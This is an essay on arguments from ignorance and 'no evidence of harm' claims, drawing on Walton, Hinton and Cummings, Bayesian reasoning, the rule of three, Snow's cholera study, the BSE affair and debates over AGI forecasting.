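# "No one knows" as a reason to dismiss a risk

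## The argument and its parts

An argument from ignorance is an inference from a lack of knowledge to a conclusion about the world. A traveller finds no stop at York in a train's timetable and concludes that the train does not stop there. A manufacturer concludes that a new chemical is harmless because nobody has tested it. Both infer "P is false" from "we do not know that P", but only the traveller reasons well. Railway companies list every stop, so the timetable would have included York if the train stopped there. If the chemical were harmful, nobody would have found out, because nobody looked.

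People may respond to warnings about food, medicines, the climate and, more recently, artificial intelligence by saying that there is no evidence of harm, that nobody can predict what will happen, or that the science is too young to tell. Speakers shift between these answers, and between the conclusions they draw from them, so they can end up using a true statement about the state of knowledge to justify a decision that has little to do with it.

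### The traditional fallacy

Logicians call the argument by its Latin name, *argumentum ad ignorantiam*. John Locke used the phrase in 1690 for something else, the debater's trick of demanding that an opponent either accept a proof or produce a better one. As the philosopher Martin Hinton (2018), in *On Arguments from Ignorance*, points out, Locke's definition does not mention a lack of evidence at all. The modern textbook fallacy does, and the linguist Louise Cummings (2015), in *The Use of “No Evidence” Statements in Public Health*, writes it in two forms. With KP for "someone knows that P is true" and ~ for "not", they are:

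~KP, therefore ~P

~K~P, therefore P

The argument has two forms, and both draw a conclusion about the world from a lack of knowledge. One dismisses a harm because nobody has established it, and the other asserts the harm because nobody has ruled it out. The legal philosopher Giovanni Tuzet, in *On the Absence of Evidence*, illustrates both with silicone breast implants: there is no scientific proof that they are unsafe, therefore they are safe; there is no scientific proof that they are safe, therefore they are unsafe. If there is no proof either way, both premises are true but the conclusions contradict each other, so the argument cannot be valid in this bare form.

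The premise of an ignorance argument is usually a no-evidence statement, a sentence of the form "there is no evidence that P". In 1999 the United Kingdom's Chief Medical Officer, Liam Donaldson, and Sir Robert May reported that they knew of no current evidence that genetic modification of food was inherently harmful. That statement could be true even if the food was unsafe. The conclusion "therefore it is not harmful" is a separate claim, which listeners often add themselves. Cummings cites a remark by the philosopher George Schedler that readers take "there is no reason to believe P" to imply, at the least, that there is reason to believe P false. An official can therefore lead an audience to believe that something is safe without saying so or having to defend the claim.

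Many philosophers have concluded that the whole pattern of argument is worthless. *Arguing from Ignorance*, a textbook chapter by Cummings (2020), collects some of their verdicts. Richard Robinson wrote in 1971 that ignorance is a good ground for suspending judgement but not for taking a side. David Kelley compared the hope of getting knowledge out of ignorance to the hope of turning brass into gold.

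### Walton's defence

The timetable is a problem for this view, since nobody suspends judgement about York. From the 1980s the Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton argued that some arguments from ignorance are sound, and that the job is to tell them from the rest. Walton (1995), in *Arguments from Ignorance*, sets ordinary respectable uses beside notorious bad ones such as the Salem witch trials. In a 2008 book with Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno, Walton gave the argument roughly this shape:

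If A were true, people would know that A was true.

People do not know that A is true.

Therefore, A is not true.

The argument depends on its first premise, which the traditional form leaves out. The premise is true for the stop at York but not for the untested chemical. Cummings says that for it to hold, the body of findings must be complete and someone must have searched it thoroughly.

Hinton accepts the general idea but objects to the wording, which doesn't specify who would know or why they would. His replacement has two premises: we have no reliable evidence of P, and it is reasonable to expect that we would have some if P were true. An opponent may challenge the first by producing evidence, or the second by arguing that evidence would not have reached us even if P were true. Hinton expects most real disputes to be about the second premise, and he says that no scheme can settle it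 for the people arguing.

In 2016, A. J. Kreider tried to do without the hidden premise. On his account, we conclude that there is no tiger in the room because that best explains why there is no sign of one. Hinton seems right to reply that this is the best explanation only because a tiger in a room would give signs. If we were looking for a colourless gas instead, its presence would explain the lack of signs just as well as its absence.

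Tuzet raises a different difficulty. Walton's scheme looks like *modus tollens* (if P then Q; not Q; therefore not P), which gives a certain conclusion when its premises are certain, yet Walton claims only plausible conclusions. Walton addressed this by softening the first premise to "if A, then one would *normally* expect B". How much the missing evidence counts then depends on how normal it would have been to find it.

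### Three premises

"There is no evidence of harm" is a report on findings that can mean either that people looked for harm and found none, or that no one has looked. Tuzet illustrates the difference with a house in the snow. Someone who checks for footprints and sees none has learned something about whether a visitor came. Someone who hasn't checked could also truthfully say "I have no evidence of a visitor", but has learned nothing. Public bodies make similarly ambiguous statements. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* discusses the World Health Organization's statement in April 2020 that there was currently no evidence that people with COVID-19 antibodies were protected from a second infection. A reader could take this to mean that scientists had looked for immunity and failed to find it, or that they had not yet looked.

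"Nobody can predict the outcome" is a claim about the future, and it can be true even when there is plenty of evidence of harm. Seismologists cannot predict the day of the next large earthquake under a given city, but they have abundant evidence that earthquakes kill people and a good theory of why the ground moves. Inability to predict also applies to good outcomes as much as bad ones. People overlook this when they infer "it will be fine" from "we have no idea what will happen", an inference that the writer Scott Alexander calls the safe uncertainty fallacy.

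"The field has no theory of how the harm would work" is a claim about explanation. Sailors died of scurvy for centuries while physicians had no correct explanation for it. The naval surgeon James Lind showed in 1747 that citrus fruit cured the disease, long before chemists isolated vitamin C. A missing mechanism is still some reason for doubt, a strong one when the supposed harm would contradict well-tested physics and a weak one when the field is new and has explained little. Sometimes the mechanism is the only thing known. A chemist may understand from a new compound's resemblance to known poisons exactly how it would poison the liver, before anyone has tested it.

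### Three conclusions

People draw at least three conclusions from these premises: that the thing is safe, that the harm is improbable, and that nothing need be done now. A single case of harm would refute the first. The second allows that the harm may happen. The third is about what to do, so no finding about the harm alone can establish it, because it depends on both how bad the harm would be and what people would have to spend or give up to prevent it.

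A case that Walton used in 1985, and returned to for years afterwards, shows the difference. A person at a firing range picks up a gun without knowing whether it is loaded. Walton's advice was to assume that it is. This is excellent advice on handling guns, but Hinton denies that anyone infers that the gun *is* loaded. They infer that it might be, and act accordingly. The premise "I do not know whether this gun is loaded" supports the conclusion "do not point it at anyone", but not "the gun is loaded" or even "the gun is probably loaded". Hinton adds that he would not point a gun at someone even if he remembered taking the bullets out. The harm would then be improbable, but it still would not follow that no precaution is necessary. He draws the same distinction with roulette, where it is prudent not to bet a fortune on black but silly to believe for that reason that black will lose.

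Hinton takes this to mean that the gun case is a rule of precaution, not an argument from ignorance. *There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* draws the boundary more widely, arguing that some ignorance-based arguments are cogent even when the claim could be true without anyone having noticed. The disagreement is partly about labels. Tuzet keeps the important distinction, between what is plausibly true and what people should *treat* as true. A court that acquits for lack of proof treats the defendant as innocent, and can properly do so even if the judge privately suspects guilt.

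Policy arguments tend to merge the question of whether a risk is real with the question of what to do about it. *On Arguments from Ignorance in Policy-Making* (Andone and Lomelí Hernández, 2022) describes how, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, policy-makers in the Netherlands and Denmark concluded that children up to the age of 12 could safely return to school because there was no evidence that the virus transmitted to them. Critics pointed out that the lack of evidence might have reflected only a lack of research. Parents who had to work at home were also pressing for schools to reopen. The decision also depended on how much closure harmed children and on the risk to other people in the building, so reopening might have been right even if children could catch the virus, or wrong even if transmission was unlikely.

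### Probability and expected harm

"No one knows" can also mean different things about probability. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight used "risk" only for cases where people can work out the odds, either from the structure of the thing, as with dice, or from records of many similar cases. Champagne makers could not tell which bottles would burst, but they knew roughly what share would, so they could treat the loss as an ordinary business cost. Knight used "uncertainty" for situations so new that there are no similar cases to count. A harm that nobody can predict may be a risk in Knight's sense, with odds available, or an uncertainty, for which they may not be.

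Other theorists allow probabilities even for one-off events, reading them as degrees of belief. The rule for revising such beliefs is named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, and its simplest form uses odds. The *prior* is the probability that a person gives to a claim before taking a particular piece of evidence into account. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Then:

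odds after the evidence = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Tuzet gives the example of someone searching a room for a man called Robert, looking behind the door, under the bed and inside the wardrobe. Suppose the searcher starts out thinking Robert is as likely as not to be there, which is odds of 1 to 1. A search that careful would miss him, say, one time in ten if he were in the room, and would always find nobody if he were not, so finding nobody has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 ÷ 1, or 0.1. Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives new odds of 0.1 to 1, a probability of about 9% that Robert is in the room.

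Suppose instead that the searcher only glances in from the doorway, and that a glance would miss Robert six times in ten. The likelihood ratio is then 0.6, and the probability that he is there falls only from 50% to about 38%. If the searcher never opens the door, "I have no evidence that he is there" is still true, but the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 50%. The likelihood ratio expresses Walton's "normally expect" as a number. The same statement can be strong evidence that Robert is absent or no evidence at all, depending on how likely the search was to find him.

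Deciding what to do about a risk takes more than a sound estimate of its probability. The usual starting point is *expected harm*, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, added up over all the possible harms if there are several. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing £10 million has an expected harm of £10,000, while an even chance of losing £1,000 has an expected harm of £500. The improbable loss is twenty times worse by this measure, and a precaution that removed it for £2,000 would be worth buying, even though the buyer could be almost sure that the loss would not happen. But the calculation requires a probability, and a person who says that no one knows may be denying that there is one.

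## Whether it is true that no one knows

"No one knows" is a claim about everyone, but most people who make it have asked very few others. Sometimes it is false because someone does know. Even when it is true of one question, someone may know the answer to the question that matters. For example, doctors may not know why a drug kills people but still be able to count the deaths.

### Who would have heard

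In *No One Knows What Science Doesn't Know* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on reasoning and the dangers of AI, describes an uncle who said at a family party that science still has no idea why things fall down. Yudkowsky told him that physicists do know, and that gravity is the curvature of spacetime. The uncle said he had never heard of anything like that.

The uncle had assumed that nobody knew what he didn't know. Yudkowsky thinks this habit made sense for most of human history. In a band of fewer than 200 hunter-gatherers, news of a discovery would reach everyone, so a person who had never heard an explanation could conclude that nobody had one. When Yudkowsky wrote, the world held more than six billion people. Nobody can question more than a tiny fraction of them or read more than a tiny fraction of what they publish, and some of what they know is not yet in print. He concludes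 that no living person can say with certainty that science does not know something. In the terms of Walton's scheme, the uncle relied on the false premise that he would have heard if anyone could explain gravity.

But certainty is a high standard. Nick, a commenter on the essay, replied that a person can know a field well enough to be highly confident that nobody in it can answer a particular question. Another commenter, Dmitri, pointed out that physicists measure a tiny fraction of the universe's electrons and generalise to the rest. Someone could similarly ask many neuroscientists whether they can explain subjective consciousness or have heard of a colleague who can. If they all said no, it would be reasonable to conclude that nobody can, though that conclusion might be wrong. By this standard, the uncle's mistake was not checking with a physicist.

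The commenters seem right, but their reply depends on how knowledge spreads in the field. It works when specialists read one another's work and whoever found the answer would want to publish it. It is safest when the answer would require an observation that nobody could have made. A third commenter notes that physicists have no access to particles at the energies where some rival theories make different predictions, so they can be confident that nobody has tested which is right. The reply is weaker when someone in another discipline might have the answer without realizing it, such as a chemist who has never thought about the disease his compound would cure.

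Published work can completely fail to show what people know when they have a reason to keep quiet. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans were probably building a bomb. A reader who took the journals at face value might have thought that physicists had nothing new to report.

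Some of Yudkowsky's commenters agreed with the uncle about gravity. They said physicists can describe what gravity does but have not found the mechanism behind it. Another commenter replied that by this standard nobody knows how a windmill works either, since every explanation rests on something still unexplained. They disagreed partly about what it means to know "how" something works. A person can be quite sure that a piano pushed off a roof will fall, whatever physicists eventually conclude about gravity's mechanism.

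### Knowing the outcome without the mechanism

In 1849 the London physician John Snow proposed that people catch cholera by swallowing something that multiplies in the gut, leaves the body in diarrhoea, and can then get onto hands and food or into drinking water. He could not say what it was. Many medical authorities blamed foul air.

Snow could test the part about water because two companies had once competed for customers across much of south London and had laid their pipes along the same streets, so next-door neighbours often had different suppliers. Both companies drew sewage-laden water from the Thames until 1852, when the Lambeth Company moved its intake upstream to Thames Ditton, beyond the reach of the city's sewers. The Southwark and Vauxhall Company kept pumping from Battersea. Snow describes in *On the Mode of Communication of Cholera* (1855) how, by the time cholera returned in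 1854, some 300,000 people of every class were divided, mostly without knowing it, into two groups that differed in little except their water.

Snow and an assistant set out to trace the water supply of each house where someone had caught a fatal case. Tenants often had no idea which company served them, because the landlord paid the bill. Snow got round this with a chemical test for salt, since the Battersea water contained about forty times as much of it. The figures for the first seven weeks of the epidemic, as the teaching text *Snow’s “Grand Experiment”* reproduces them, were:

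| Water supply | Deaths per 10,000 houses | Cholera deaths | Houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southwark and Vauxhall | 315 | 1,263 | 40,046 |
| Lambeth | 37 | 98 | 26,107 |
| Rest of London | 59 | 1,422 | 256,423 |

Over seven weeks, cholera killed between eight and nine times as many people per house among the Southwark and Vauxhall Company's customers as among the Lambeth Company's. The Southwark and Vauxhall figure includes districts that Lambeth's pipes did not reach, so the comparison is not only between neighbours. Snow later obtained better counts of houses and could exclude those districts in *Cholera and the Water Supply in the South Districts of London* (1856). In the area both companies supplied, cholera killed about 47 in every 10,000 Southwark and Vauxhall customers over the same seven weeks, and about 7 in every 10,000 of Lambeth's.

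The ratio was about six to one over the whole epidemic, falling from nearly fourteen to one in the first four weeks to about five to one in the last ten. Snow expected it to fall somewhat, because cholera would also pass from person to person and reach people whose water was clean.

In 1855 the government's Committee for Scientific Inquiries had its own explanation, which Snow's did not fit. It thought that a ferment drifting through the atmosphere turned rotting matter into poison, and that this happened more in air than in water. On this theory, foul water could make an epidemic worse without carrying anything from one patient to the next. *Selective suppression by the medical establishment of unwelcome research findings* gives the usual account, that the committee rejected Snow's explanation although nobody could deny the eight- or ninefold difference. But the committee's verdict that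 "we see no reason to adopt this belief", quoted by Paneth, Vinten-Johansen and colleagues (1998) in *A Rivalry of Foulness*, was about Snow's account of a separate outbreak around the Broad Street pump in Soho.

The microscopist Arthur Hassall, one of its own scientists, may have seen the cause of cholera. He found huge numbers of tiny organisms, which he called vibriones, in every sample of cholera patients' discharge that he examined, but he decided that they flourished there because of the disease. About thirty years later, Robert Koch identified a bacterium of this kind as the cause.

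John Simon, a member of the committee, studied the two companies again the following year. His *Report on the Last Two Cholera-Epidemics of London* (1856) explains that the committee had been reserved about water in 1855 partly because its own household figures were not ready. The completed figures showed 130 deaths per 10,000 people for Southwark and Vauxhall and 37 for Lambeth. In the epidemic of 1848–49, both companies had supplied filthy water. Between the two epidemics the death rate among Lambeth's customers fell from 125 to 37, while among Southwark and Vauxhall's it rose from 118 to 130. It would be hard to explain these changes by a fixed difference between the two sets of customers. Simon estimated that two-thirds of the Southwark and Vauxhall dead would have lived if they had drunk their neighbours' water. He recalled that the company's directors had called the water "unexceptionably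 good", and that eminent chemists had denied that anyone could connect cholera with water quality anywhere in the world.

Snow complained that Simon's ratio of three and a half to one was too low, and insisted on six to one in a letter that The Times printed as *Cholera and the water supply* (1856). Simon's office had matched lists of addresses instead of visiting the houses, and many houses had irregular numbers or none. Snow argued that because far more people had died in Southwark and Vauxhall houses, careless matching would wrongly move about five deaths to Lambeth for every one it moved the other way.

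Both men therefore accepted the outcome in 1856, but they disagreed on the mechanism. Simon accepted specific contagion only in the late 1870s, according to the City of London's *Report of the Medical Officer of Health for Port of London* (1969). A householder did not need to wait for Simon to change his mind before choosing between the companies. Parliament had not waited for either man's figures, since a law of 1852 already required the change of source that Southwark and Vauxhall eventually made.

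The mechanism still mattered for other places. If decaying matter in water was the danger, Simon had to explain why many London wells as dirty as the one in Broad Street had caused no comparable outbreak, and why an inquiry in Munich had failed to connect cholera with the city's wells. Snow could explain this, because in his account dirty water did not spread cholera until a patient's discharges got into it. A cesspool had been leaking into the Broad Street well for months, with only a few scattered cases nearby, until someone in the house above it caught cholera. More than 500 people then fell ill within two or three days. People who know an outcome but not its mechanism can be confident about conditions like those they have observed, but much less confident about new ones. This also applies to AI developers, who can count a model's errors even though they can't fully explain its answers.

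### Not knowing when

Astronomers can say that the Sun will not run out of hydrogen for about five billion years, because they know how much it has and how fast it burns. Knowing that something is far off is different from not knowing when it will happen, but people often describe both in the same words. A researcher may say that a machine is fifty years away when all they know is that they don't see how to build it.

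In his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky made this argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. He argued that researchers could know AGI was decades away only if they knew which pieces were missing and how hard each would be to find, which they are unlikely to know until the work is nearly complete. Until then, they judge how far off AGI is by how hard the problem feels with today's tools, and the tools improve. The date also depends on whoever knows most, and everyone else is in something like the uncle's position.

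His historical examples are memorable but need some checking. He says that Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901, two years before they flew, that powered flight was fifty years away. The source is Wilbur, who admitted to the forecast at a dinner in Paris in 1908. If he remembered correctly, he made it at the end of a discouraging gliding season, in which the brothers' machine had produced far less lift than they had calculated. Within months they had built a wind tunnel and found better figures, which made the forecast out of date.

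Enrico Fermi is a less clear example. Yudkowsky says that in 1939 Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he ran one under a Chicago stadium. In the physicist Leo Szilard's later account, Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" and, when their colleague Isidor Rabi pressed him, put it at ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent is not remote if we may die of it. Szilard's account matches Yudkowsky's figure, but Fermi was estimating whether a chain reaction was possible at all, and he was soon doing experiments to find out. Yudkowsky also believes Fermi said "fifty years" in 1940, but admits that he did not keep the citation, so the remark is weak evidence.

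He also says Ernest Rutherford dismissed energy from nuclear fission as "moonshine" in 1933, but fission wasn't discovered until the end of 1938. Rutherford was talking about bombarding atoms with particles, and he was right about the methods of the day.

Even if the examples are accurate, Yudkowsky chose them, which is a more serious problem. People rarely retell stories of experts who correctly said that something was decades away. Errors in the other direction are also easy to find. The Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted in 1955 that fusion energy would be controlled within two decades, and in 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Yudkowsky accepts part of this. He claims only that experts say "fifty years" both when something is two years away and when it really is fifty.

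How useful it is to hear experts say that an invention is decades away depends on how much more often they say this about distant inventions than about close ones. Suppose they say it of 90% of distant inventions and 30% of close ones. The likelihood ratio is then 3, so hearing it should move someone from even odds to 3 to 1 that the invention is distant. If they say it of 80% of close ones instead, the ratio is only about 1.1, and their opinion is almost no evidence. Yudkowsky seems to think the truth is closer to the second case, but his examples can't establish that, since in all of them the invention was close and the expert was wrong.

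Even a good forecaster will sometimes look foolish. Someone who rolls a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1 should expect to need twenty rolls. The expected wait is still twenty after fifty rolls without a 1, and even just before the roll that finally shows one. Wilbur Wright's forecast of fifty years might have been an innocent error of this kind. But even when the expected wait is twenty rolls, the die has a 5% chance of showing a 1 on the next roll and nearly a 10% chance of doing so within two. The part of Yudkowsky's case that holds without the anecdotes is that a person who does not know when something will happen has not ruled out that it will happen soon.

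He also asked researchers what they *could* rule out. At a conference where most of a panel agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked for the least impressive achievement they were very confident nobody would manage within two years. After a silence, he got two hesitant answers: a robot that could put away the contents of a dishwasher without breaking anything, and a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which a program needs common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. Programs were then scoring 50 to 60%. The Winograd forecast seems to have held for its two years but not much longer, since a language model reached about 90% in 2019.

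Yudkowsky took the silence to mean that the panel had no worked-out model of progress. He may have concluded this too quickly, since a builder can know that a cathedral will take decades without being able to name the smallest job the masons won't finish within two years. But unlike the builder, the panellists had no plan for AGI and no record of earlier examples.

A 2017 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They asked 352 machine-learning researchers when there would be an even chance of machines outperforming people. The combined answer was about 45 years for every task and about 120 years for every occupation, although a machine that could do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job. The researchers asked about occupations had first estimated dates for several particular jobs, which may have made their final answer later. A forecast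 that changes by 75 years depending on how the question is asked is weak evidence that such machines are far off.

When Yudkowsky wrote in 2017, researchers did not know how to make a machine write software, pass professional examinations or converse on almost any subject. AI systems have since learned to do all three. It would have been a bad argument to say that any of these abilities was decades away because nobody knew how to build it, though this does not tell us when anyone will build AGI.

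### Forecasts of good news

The economist Tyler Cowen says that nobody can foresee what will happen with AI. Anyone who makes such a claim gives up forecasts of benefit as well as harm. People miss this because the forecast of benefit is often unstated. A minister who says "nobody can predict what this technology will do, so we shouldn't hold it back" is probably counting on growth or better medicine, and would be less relaxed about an equally unpredictable technology with no expected benefits.

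A simple test is to ask what benefits the speaker expects, and how they know. Suppose a company tells a parliamentary committee that the effects of its product are impossible to predict, and then tells investors that the product will double their customers' output. It might be able to defend both statements, because some benefits are easier to foresee than harms. A year-long trial can measure how well a vaccine protects people, for example, but not its effects after thirty years. But then the company should say that it can predict only some effects, and explain why those are the good ones.

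A speaker might also point out that most new technologies have left people better off. This is a reasonable argument, but it is a forecast based on past cases, and a critic may ask whether the new technology is enough like the old ones. A speaker who makes this argument can't then reply "no one knows" when the critic cites past cases of harm.

The test applies equally to people who give warnings, since someone who dismisses every promised benefit as guesswork can't treat a predicted disaster as certain. The test also gives no reason to think the disaster is more likely. Someone who sincerely believes that nothing about the outcome can be foreseen may still want to go ahead, but has to defend that choice on grounds other than its expected results, such as people's freedom to build what they like.

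## When finding no evidence of harm is evidence of safety

As in the search for Robert, finding nothing lowers the probability of harm more when the search was more likely to find any harm that existed. Suppose a regulator thinks a new food additive has a 10% chance of damaging people's livers and asks a laboratory to test it. The *detection probability* is the chance that the laboratory would find the damage if the additive caused it. For simplicity, assume the laboratory never reports damage that the additive doesn't cause.

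If 100 of 1,000 additives like this one are harmful, a laboratory with a detection probability of 95% catches 95 of them and passes the other 5, along with the 900 harmless ones. An additive that has passed therefore has a 5 in 905 chance of being harmful, or about 0.6%. A laboratory with a detection probability of 5% catches only 5 harmful additives and passes 95, so an additive that has passed has a 95 in 995 chance of being harmful. That is about 9.5%, only slightly below the 10% chance before testing.

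For any prior *p* and detection probability *d*, the formula is:

probability of harm after finding nothing = p(1 − d) ÷ (1 − pd)

False alarms make little difference here. If the better laboratory wrongly failed a fifth of the harmless additives, it would pass 720 of them, and the chance that an additive it passed was harmful would rise only to 5 in 725, or about 0.7%.

When a search that had some chance of finding harm finds none, harm becomes less likely, so the common saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is wrong as a general rule. It is a fair warning about searches that had almost no chance of finding harm. A critic who would have treated liver damage in a safety test as evidence of harm has to treat a clean result as evidence of safety, though that evidence may be very weak.

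Repeating a search for harm helps if the searchers make different mistakes. If ten laboratories each miss real damage half the time, independently of one another, they will all miss it about once in a thousand tries. But if the damage takes five years to appear and all ten stop after three months, they will all miss it. The number of studies that found no harm is therefore a poor guide to safety. A company can also pay for research where harm is unlikely to be found, as tobacco companies did.

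The best way to learn how likely a test is to detect harm is to try it on something known to be harmful. Scientists call this a positive control. If a laboratory cannot detect liver damage from a known poison, its failure to find damage from an additive is only weak evidence that the additive is safe.

### The rule of three

Detection probability also depends on how common the harm is. Suppose that a drug causes liver failure in a fraction *r* of the people who take it. The chance that *n* patients all escape is (1 − r) multiplied by itself *n* times. This falls to 5% when *r* is about 3 ÷ n, which gives statisticians their *rule of three*: if no harm occurs in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/n. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained the rule to doctors in 1983 in a paper called *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

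If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has liver failure, the upper bound on the risk is 1 in 1,000, because at that rate there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing no cases. The bound shows how large a risk the trial could easily have missed, and is not an estimate of the risk itself. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, there would be about a 74% chance of seeing no cases. The trial would probably find no liver failure, but the drug would then cause about 1,000 cases among ten million users.

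The rule assumes that the patients resemble the people who will later take the drug, that any harm appears before the trial ends, and that doctors can recognise when the drug has caused it. The last assumption fails for harms that are common even without the drug. If a drug causes a few extra heart attacks, nobody can confidently blame it for any particular one, so researchers have to compare patients who take it with patients who don't. A small comparison can easily miss a real difference, whether it tests a drug or, as one recent trial did, AI help for laboratory novices.

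### Harms that would leave no observers

Some catastrophes cannot appear in the historical record because nobody would survive to write it. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this gap the "anthropic shadow" in a 2010 paper of that name.

Suppose that half of 1,000 Earth-like planets suffer a certain kind of catastrophe, and that it kills everyone on 90% of the planets it strikes. People remain on the 500 planets it missed and on 50 of those it struck. Only those 50, or about 9% of the 550 inhabited planets, have such a catastrophe in their history. The true rate was 50%, so anyone who judged the danger from these histories would underestimate it more than fivefold. If the catastrophe always killed everyone, no inhabited planet would have one in its history, however often it happened.

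Ćirković and his colleagues apply this to asteroid impacts and very large volcanic eruptions, among other dangers. For asteroids, the Moon's craters provide a partial remedy, because they remain whether or not anyone on Earth survives.

Philosophers disagree about how much the anthropic shadow should change estimates of risk. Teruji Thomas argued in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that the shadow does not bias these estimates. If these catastrophes were common, people would be less likely to exist, so a critic can treat our existence as evidence that such catastrophes are rare. Philosophers dispute whether people may use their own existence as evidence in this way or must take it as given before they look at the record. The dispute matters little for a new technology, because a long history without a disaster does not test a technology that was absent for nearly all of it.

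### A closed record and a thorough search

Cummings does not use probabilities, but her two conditions for a good ignorance argument, a closed (that is, complete) record and an exhaustive search of it, fit the calculation well:

detection probability = chance that real harm would have entered the record × chance that the searchers would find it there

If both chances are 90%, the detection probability is 81%. If one of them falls to 10%, the detection probability falls to 9%, and even raising the other to 100% would only bring it up to 10%. A committee that has read every paper on a chemical may still learn little if nobody has done the long-term studies, and so may a committee that hasn't read the good studies that exist.

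Cummings says that officials often hint at these conditions with an adjective. "No evidence whatever" suggests a thorough search, while "no current evidence" suggests that the record may change. She treats such words as part of the logic of the statement, but a speaker can add "whatever" without having searched any harder. "No convincing evidence" needs particular care, because a speaker can say it when there is quite a lot of evidence that they found unconvincing.

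Listeners also need to notice which harm the speaker is denying. In January 2012 Bruce Keogh, the medical director of England's National Health Service, presented an expert group's interim report on breast implants made by the French company PIP. The group knew of no evidence that PIP implants carried a higher risk of breast cancer than other silicone implants, but that comparison covered only cancer. In its final report that June, the group concluded that PIP implants were at least twice as likely to rupture as other silicone implants.

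### Mad cow disease

In November 1986, vets identified a new disease in British cattle. The animals became nervous, overreacted to sounds and touch, and had trouble controlling their hind legs. Under the microscope, their brains were full of holes like a sponge, so the vets called the disease bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE). Newspapers called it mad cow disease. It belongs to a small family of fatal brain diseases that scientists now attribute to prions, misshapen proteins that make other proteins misfold. Sheep get one called scrapie, and people get a rare one called Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD).

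Farmers had spread BSE by feeding cattle on meal made from the remains of other cattle. John Pattison, who chaired the government's Spongiform Encephalopathy Advisory Committee, reports 60 cases in the United Kingdom in 1986, 7,137 in 1989 and 36,682 in 1992 (*The emergence of bovine spongiform encephalopathy and related diseases*, 1998).

BSE was too new for anyone to have seen its effects on people, so scientists reasoned from the sheep disease scrapie. In 1987 Paul Brown and colleagues finished a 15-year study of CJD in France and a review of the world literature. They found no sign that people caught CJD from sheep, and concluded that scrapie does not pass to humans. According to Cummings, the main scientific assessments of BSE then relied on the analogy that, because BSE is similar to scrapie and scrapie does not infect people, BSE would not either.

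The analogy was already doubtful by 1990, when vets in Bristol diagnosed a similar brain disease in a domestic cat. British sheep had carried scrapie for about 250 years without anyone finding it in cats, so BSE evidently could infect species that scrapie did not. The advisory committee held an emergency meeting on 17 May and told the Chief Medical Officer, Donald Acheson, that any risk from eating beef was minute and that there was "no scientific justification for not eating British beef".

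Cummings defends one earlier use of the same reasoning. When government vets chose which animals to inject with BSE, they left out cats because scrapie had never infected them. The experiments were slow and expensive, and the vets had to begin somewhere. That seems fair, since a wrong guess about cats only meant that they learned something later. Using the same reasoning to tell the public that beef was safe was different, because people could die if the guess was wrong.

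The government did take precautions. In July 1988 it banned cattle and sheep remains from cattle feed, and in November 1989 it banned the cattle tissues most likely to be infectious, such as brain and spinal cord, from human food. In 1990 it set up a unit to watch for unusual cases of CJD. Officials were therefore acting as though BSE might infect people while telling the public there was no evidence that it did.

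In January 1994 newspapers reported that a 15-year-old girl might have caught CJD from beef. Kenneth Calman, who had succeeded Acheson, replied that there was "no evidence whatever" that BSE caused CJD, and "not the slightest evidence" that eating beef or hamburgers did. Both statements may have been true. The surveillance unit had been looking for nearly four years, and its search was reasonably good, but it was much too early to rule out a link because prion diseases can take decades to appear. Some people in Papua New Guinea developed one of them, kuru, more than 40 years after catching it at funerals where mourners ate the dead.

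Suppose that, if BSE could infect people, there was a 10% chance that doctors would have recognised human cases by January 1994. Someone who had started with a 10% probability that BSE could infect people should then have lowered it only to about 9% when no cases were found. According to Pattison, the patients whom doctors later diagnosed started falling ill in 1994, at an average of two every three months.

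The delay also hid good news. Cattle take about five years to show signs of BSE, so the 1988 feed ban did not begin to reduce the number of cases until 1993. Anyone judging the ban by the record total of 1992 would have thought it had failed. Farmers also slaughtered most infected cattle before they fell ill. Epidemiologists estimated that about a million cattle had been infected, but only 170,000 cases were recorded, so counting sick cattle revealed only about one infection in six.

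There was also a false alarm in 1995, when doctors confirmed CJD in a third and then a fourth British farmer within six years. This was very unlikely to happen by chance. But the farmers had the ordinary form of the disease, and farmers turned out to be overrepresented among CJD patients even in countries without BSE. No more British farmers had developed CJD when Pattison wrote in 1998.

Two teenagers died of CJD in Britain in May and October of the same year. That October, Calman repeated that there was "currently no scientific evidence of a link" between eating meat and CJD, and that beef was safe. He added that the surveillance unit would have to continue for some years because CJD takes so long to develop. Cummings praises this as a rare example of an official admitting that the evidence was still incomplete. It was more honest than the 1994 statement, but the long development time Calman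 cited was also a reason not to call beef safe just because nobody had found a link.

On 20 March 1996 the government announced that ten people had a new variant of CJD, and that BSE had probably caused it. Laboratory work confirmed the connection the following year. Mice injected with brain tissue from patients fell ill after the same delay, and with the same pattern of brain damage, as mice given BSE.

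Lord Phillips led a public inquiry into the affair, and its report was published in 16 volumes in 2000. He and his team complained that the public kept hearing the same "refrains", that there was no evidence of transmission to humans and that beef was safe to eat, and judged that "risk communication in relation to BSE was flawed". They did not think the government had lied. Ministers and officials believed the danger was remote and feared causing a panic, so they tried to reassure people. The inquiry team thought this was a mistake and said people felt betrayed when the truth came out.

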